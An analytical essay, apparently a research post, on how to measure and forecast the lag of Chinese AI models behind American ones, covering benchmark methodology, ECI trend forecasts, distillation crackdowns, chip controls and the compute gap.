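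Hosts may also compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and half that at 8 bits. Compression usually reduces accuracy only slightly, and not at all if the developer trained the model for the smaller format. Epoch AI's data includes some compressed versions, such as an 8-bit copy of GLM-4.5. If these affect the estimated lag, they lengthen it, but there is no good estimate of how much. Closed developers can compress their models too, but customers then get the compressed version, so testing it is fair.

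The harness is the software, prompts, tools and token budget around a model. Its effect is easier to see because two organisations have run the same American models on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% in CAISI's tests and about 69% in the ARC Prize Foundation's, while GPT-5.5 scored 79% and 85%. Each model's score therefore differed by about six percentage points depending on who ran the test.

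That doesn't distort the comparison if one tester runs every model and the harness suits them all equally, but mixing sources can. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% in CAISI's tests, which is 17 points below CAISI's score for Opus 4.6 but 23 points below the foundation's score for Opus 4.6. Mixing sources can also make the lag look shorter, if a Chinese developer's own result, from a harness tuned to its model, is compared with an independent tester's result for an American model.

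People outside the company can't tell exactly whether a closed service's answer came from a single model or from a model with extra tools and hidden instructions. Epoch AI's May data include runs of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro through OpenAI's web app, whereas testers usually run an open model's weights directly and add any tools or instructions themselves. Extra components on the American side lengthen the measured lag. An analyst comparing products should include them, but one comparing the underlying models should try to exclude them.

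Safeguards, by contrast, can make the lag look shorter than it is. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 "with fallback", which presumably means that another model takes over when Fable 5 declines to answer. If the fallback model is weaker, the combination scores lower than the unrestricted Mythos 5 would. The comparison then understates the lag behind what Anthropic has built, though it correctly measures the lag behind what Anthropic sells to the public.

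**The reasoning budget.** How long a model may think before it answers can matter as much as several months of progress. In October 2025 Epoch AI still gave separate scores to the same model at different settings:

| Model | Without extended thinking | With up to 32,000 tokens of thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136.2 | 139.0 | 2.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.0 | 142.4 | 4.4 points |

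At a rate of 14 points a year, a 4.4-point difference equals 3.8 months. A tester who ran a Chinese model with little or no thinking and an American one at full effort could measure an apparent lag of nearly four months between two equally good models.

The returns from more thinking diminish quickly. Doubling Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking allowance from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens added only 0.1 points, and GPT-5 scored 1.5 points lower at its high setting than at its medium one. More thinking is unlikely to have made GPT-5 worse, so the drop is probably noise and gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary by chance.

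Epoch AI now gives each model a single score, based on its best result on each benchmark. That mostly solves the problem of a badly chosen setting, but it slightly favours models that testers have run more often, since each extra run adds another chance of a lucky result. The May data contain at least five settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and four for GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek-V3.2 has two entries that differ only in the host. This imbalance probably makes China's lag on the ECI look a little too long. Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro at as many settings as its American rivals would show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

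## Estimating how long China will take to match today's American models

More tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro would show more precisely where China stands today, but not when a Chinese model will match today's best American ones. The time until then is the forward-looking lag. It can be much longer than the backward-looking lag, which is the time since American models were at China's current level. A sudden jump in American capabilities gives China further to catch up, but doesn't change how long ago American models were at China's current level.

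The invented models from the beginning show the effect. C2 scored 60 on 1 October, up from C1's 44 seven months earlier, so the Chinese record was rising by about 2.3 points a month. If it keeps that pace, the forward-looking lag of an American model is

forward-looking lag = (t_CN − t_US) + (S_US − S_CN) / c.

Here t_CN and t_US are the release dates of the best Chinese model and the American one, S_CN and S_US are their scores, and c is the Chinese pace in points a month. A3 came out a month before C2 and scored 72, so its lag is 1 + 12/2.3, or 6.2 months. A4 came out two months after C2 and scored 85, so its lag is −2 + 25/2.3, or 8.9 months. The backward-looking lag on A4's release day is only seven months.

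The two lags also differ if one country's models are improving faster than the other's. A 7-point gap is six months of progress at 14 points a year, but more than eight months at 10 points a year.

### The forecast for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was a jump of this kind. In July, scaling01 extended trend lines through Chinese models' ECI scores to estimate when China would match it.

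Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had published one on its own version of the index. An analyst can convert between the two versions by fitting a line through the models that have both scores. scaling01 estimated an ECI of 161 this way, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166, and cites two other conversions that gave 161 and 161.5. All three start from the same Anthropic score, so they would share any error in it. Claude Fable 5, a closely related model, is a better check because Epoch AI scored it directly, giving it 160 at the time.

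| Trend line | Reaches 161 | Months after 7 April 2026 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese records | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7 to 14.4 |
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6 to 12.5 |

The same national trend lines gave a backward-looking lag of 6.1 months, so the forward-looking lag was almost twice as long.

The forecasts conflict, since China can't first reach 161 in March if Moonshot gets there in December. They differ because their trend lines have different slopes. By the author's calculation, a national line that passes through Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 in mid-July and reaches 161 in March rises by only about 8.5 points a year, while scaling01 gives 13.8 for Moonshot's line and 16.2 for Z.ai's. Moonshot's and Z.ai's scores are rising faster than those of any other Chinese developer, and companies picked for fast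 growth often slow down afterwards. But a country catches up as soon as its first company does, so having several strong contenders brings the date forward. A date between the company forecasts and the national one seems most reasonable.

The ranges in the table are too narrow, because they leave out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score of 161. If its true score was 158, Moonshot's line would have reached it in early October 2026, but if it was 166, the line won't reach it until May 2027. A smooth line can also cross a score months before any company has a new model to release.

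### Checking the forecast against newer scores

By September, Epoch AI had raised Kimi K3's score to 157.3 and Fable 5's by about 2.5 points. If Mythos Preview's score would have risen as much as Fable 5's, its September score would be about 163.5. Kimi K3 would then trail it by 6.2 points, slightly more than the 5.5 points in July.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may have closed that gap in October. Raschka matches it with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. If the two models also match on the ECI, China reached Mythos Preview's level 6.5 months after the announcement, earlier than any of the three ranges.

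But Kimi K3 was just below Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index in July and still scored five points below it on the ECI. If Kimi K3.1 Pro falls short of Fable 5.1 by the same amount, its ECI would be about 159, more than four points below Mythos Preview. We can't confirm or refute the forecast until Epoch AI publishes a score for Kimi K3.1 Pro or for the newer Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4.

The September scores suggest that the national line was too slow. The Chinese record rose from 148.2 in late January to 157.3 in mid-July, a pace of 19.5 points a year. The table below applies the formula above to Kimi K3's September score at three paces, giving the author's estimates for Mythos Preview and for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

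| Chinese pace | Matches Mythos Preview (163.5) | Matches Claude Fable 5.2 (174) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 points a year (national line) | April 2027, after 12 months | July 2028, after 20 months |
| 13.8 points a year (Moonshot's line) | December 2026, after 9 months | October 2027, after 11 months |
| 19.5 points a year (January to July 2026) | November 2026, after 7 months | May 2027, after 6 months |

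The estimates for Fable 5.2 are rougher because Epoch AI changed its fitting method between the two scores. They still show how much a forecast depends on the assumed pace, since three defensible paces give estimates that differ by more than a year for a model 17 points ahead.

### The warning of nine months

In October 2026, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that their lag behind the best American models could grow from roughly 3–6 months to 9 months if Chinese companies could no longer distil American models at all, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been blocking it more effectively. In September, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected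 distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

DeepSeek's estimate, as reported, covers only the loss of distillation, so a shortage of chips could add to it. This condition is easy to miss in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which puts "up to nine months" in a headline that also cites export controls as a cause. The figure happens to be close to scaling01's forecasts for Moonshot and Z.ai, but those forecasts assume that past trends continue, including whatever help the companies got from American models.

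DeepSeek's researchers presumably know better than outsiders how much they rely on distillation, but the article gives no index or method for their estimate. A complete cutoff also looks unlikely. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

Partly blocking Chinese labs from distilling American models might not achieve much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Blocking nine-tenths of that would still leave 10 billion. However, distilling newer abilities, such as long agent tasks, may take far more data than distilling R1's did, and there are signs that existing blocks already hurt Chinese labs.

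Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but hasn't, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A US rule in force since 19 November could delay the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule requires licences for Chinese companies to use large clusters of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, starting at the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100s.

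Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent its computing power overseas. It expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, and Faisal reports that Kimi K4 might not arrive until about mid-2027. If Kimi K3.1 Pro falls short of Mythos Preview's level and Moonshot releases nothing else before K4, the company will have taken about 15 months to match that level, well outside scaling01's range.

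Longer intervals between releases raise the lag even if each new model comes out as close behind the Americans as the last one. If a single company set every Chinese record, going from six months between releases to twelve would add three months to the average lag and six months to the longest. In practice, companies release models between each other's releases. Moonshot and Z.ai set four of the six Chinese records on the ECI between January and July 2026, and Alibaba set the other two. The effect on China's overall lag would therefore be smaller, though probably not small.

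### If American companies slowed down

In September 2026, several heads of American AI companies called for "pacing" the frontier, which means developing AI more slowly than they could. A common objection is that China would catch up within months. This seems to follow from the lag, since a country six months behind a leader that stops should catch up in six months.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, reply that this treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. They divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, talent and data. The other part comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. If American companies slowed down, some of this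 second part would slow down too.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Let America gain u points a year and China gain

c = h + k × u,

where h is the homegrown pace and k is how strongly Chinese progress depends on American progress. Suppose both countries now gain 14 points a year and China is 7 points behind, so the lag is six months. That fits h = 14 and k = 0, but it fits h = 7 and k = 0.5, or h = 0 and k = 1, just as well. The cases differ only once America slows down:

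| Part of Chinese progress that depends on America | China catches up if the American pace halves | China catches up if American progress stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | after 12 months | after 6 months |
| Half | after 24 months | after 12 months |
| All | never | never |

"Never" is too strong, because Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models until they matched them. But the example supports tilmanr and Schaeffer's main point, that we can't tell from the present lag which row is the real one.

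Nobody has measured k. *America First*, a post by the blogger mtslive, proposes tracking what proportion of each non-American release derives from the public abilities of American models, but admits the idea is speculative. Anthropic believes the proportion is large. It attributes China's small lag to talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation, though it competes with the companies it accuses of distillation.

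scaling01 suggests an indirect test. American companies block many answers about hacking and biological or chemical weapons, so a developer that relied heavily on distillation should have models that are weak in those fields. GLM-5.2 fitted this in July, since it trailed American models by much more on the British institute's simulated network than on Z.ai's own coding tests.

Distillation explains Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, much less well. Z.ai reports that it scored almost as high on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview did in CAISI's tests. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview and Fable 5 make it very unlikely that Z.ai learned those skills from either model's answers. Z.ai may have distilled general coding ability from other American models and built on that, but this evidence suggests that a good part of Chinese progress in cyber would continue through an American slowdown.

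### Whether the lag is steady enough to extrapolate

The simplest way to forecast the lag is to ignore these causes and assume it will stay as it has been. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. It can't close the gap even by stealing American secrets and models, because it has less computing power.

The Chinese lag behind Mythos Preview on the ECI has probably already exceeded that range. No Chinese model was near its level on 1 September, and the strongest candidate since then, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out more than six months after Mythos Preview was announced. But if Kimi K3.1 Pro has reached the level of Fable 5, which was released to the public in June, the lag behind that model was only four and a half months.

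The lag has been roughly steady, which is surprising given the American advantage in computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. The estimated advantage of a leading American company over a Chinese counterpart is smaller, about 3.5 times, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If Chinese companies worked independently at that disadvantage, they would make about half a year of American progress each year, so the lag would grow by almost six months a year. In past data, it has not grown nearly that fast. Either computing power has mattered less so far than Parrack assumes, or something is helping Chinese companies keep up.

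Epoch AI looked for what might let Chinese companies keep up with less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on answers from their models, but only if these approaches help it more than they help the leaders.

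Inventing better methods probably doesn't help Chinese companies catch up, because the leaders can pay for more experiments and better researchers, and some inventions work best at large scale. Copying can be fast. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy too. Even a company that understood a new method on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, so copying alone could hardly bring the lag close to zero.

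Distillation is the most promising explanation. When researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, the computing power needed fell several-fold for graduate-level science questions and by far more for a mathematics test. For broad ability, Epoch AI guesses that the reduction is several-fold but less than tenfold. Chinese companies still have to do the large-scale trial-and-error training that reasoning models need themselves, because distillation can't replace it.

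Epoch AI agrees with tilmanr and Schaeffer that American models help Chinese ones a lot, but it considers computing power more important. It tentatively explains the steady lag by the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, which hasn't changed much. In April 2026 it thought the lag was unlikely to shrink much over the next two or three years and might grow, because American companies were building enormous data centres and could increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research. It was less sure about the longer run, when China may make enough good chips of its own.

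If that explanation is right, a trend line is a good forecast only while the ratio of computing power and access to American models stay about the same. Both were changing by November. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It is looking for capacity in Europe, but a person familiar with its operations said computing power inside China couldn't make up the shortfall. Forecasts based on the first half of 2026, including the May 2027 date for matching Fable 5.2, are therefore more likely to be too early than too late.
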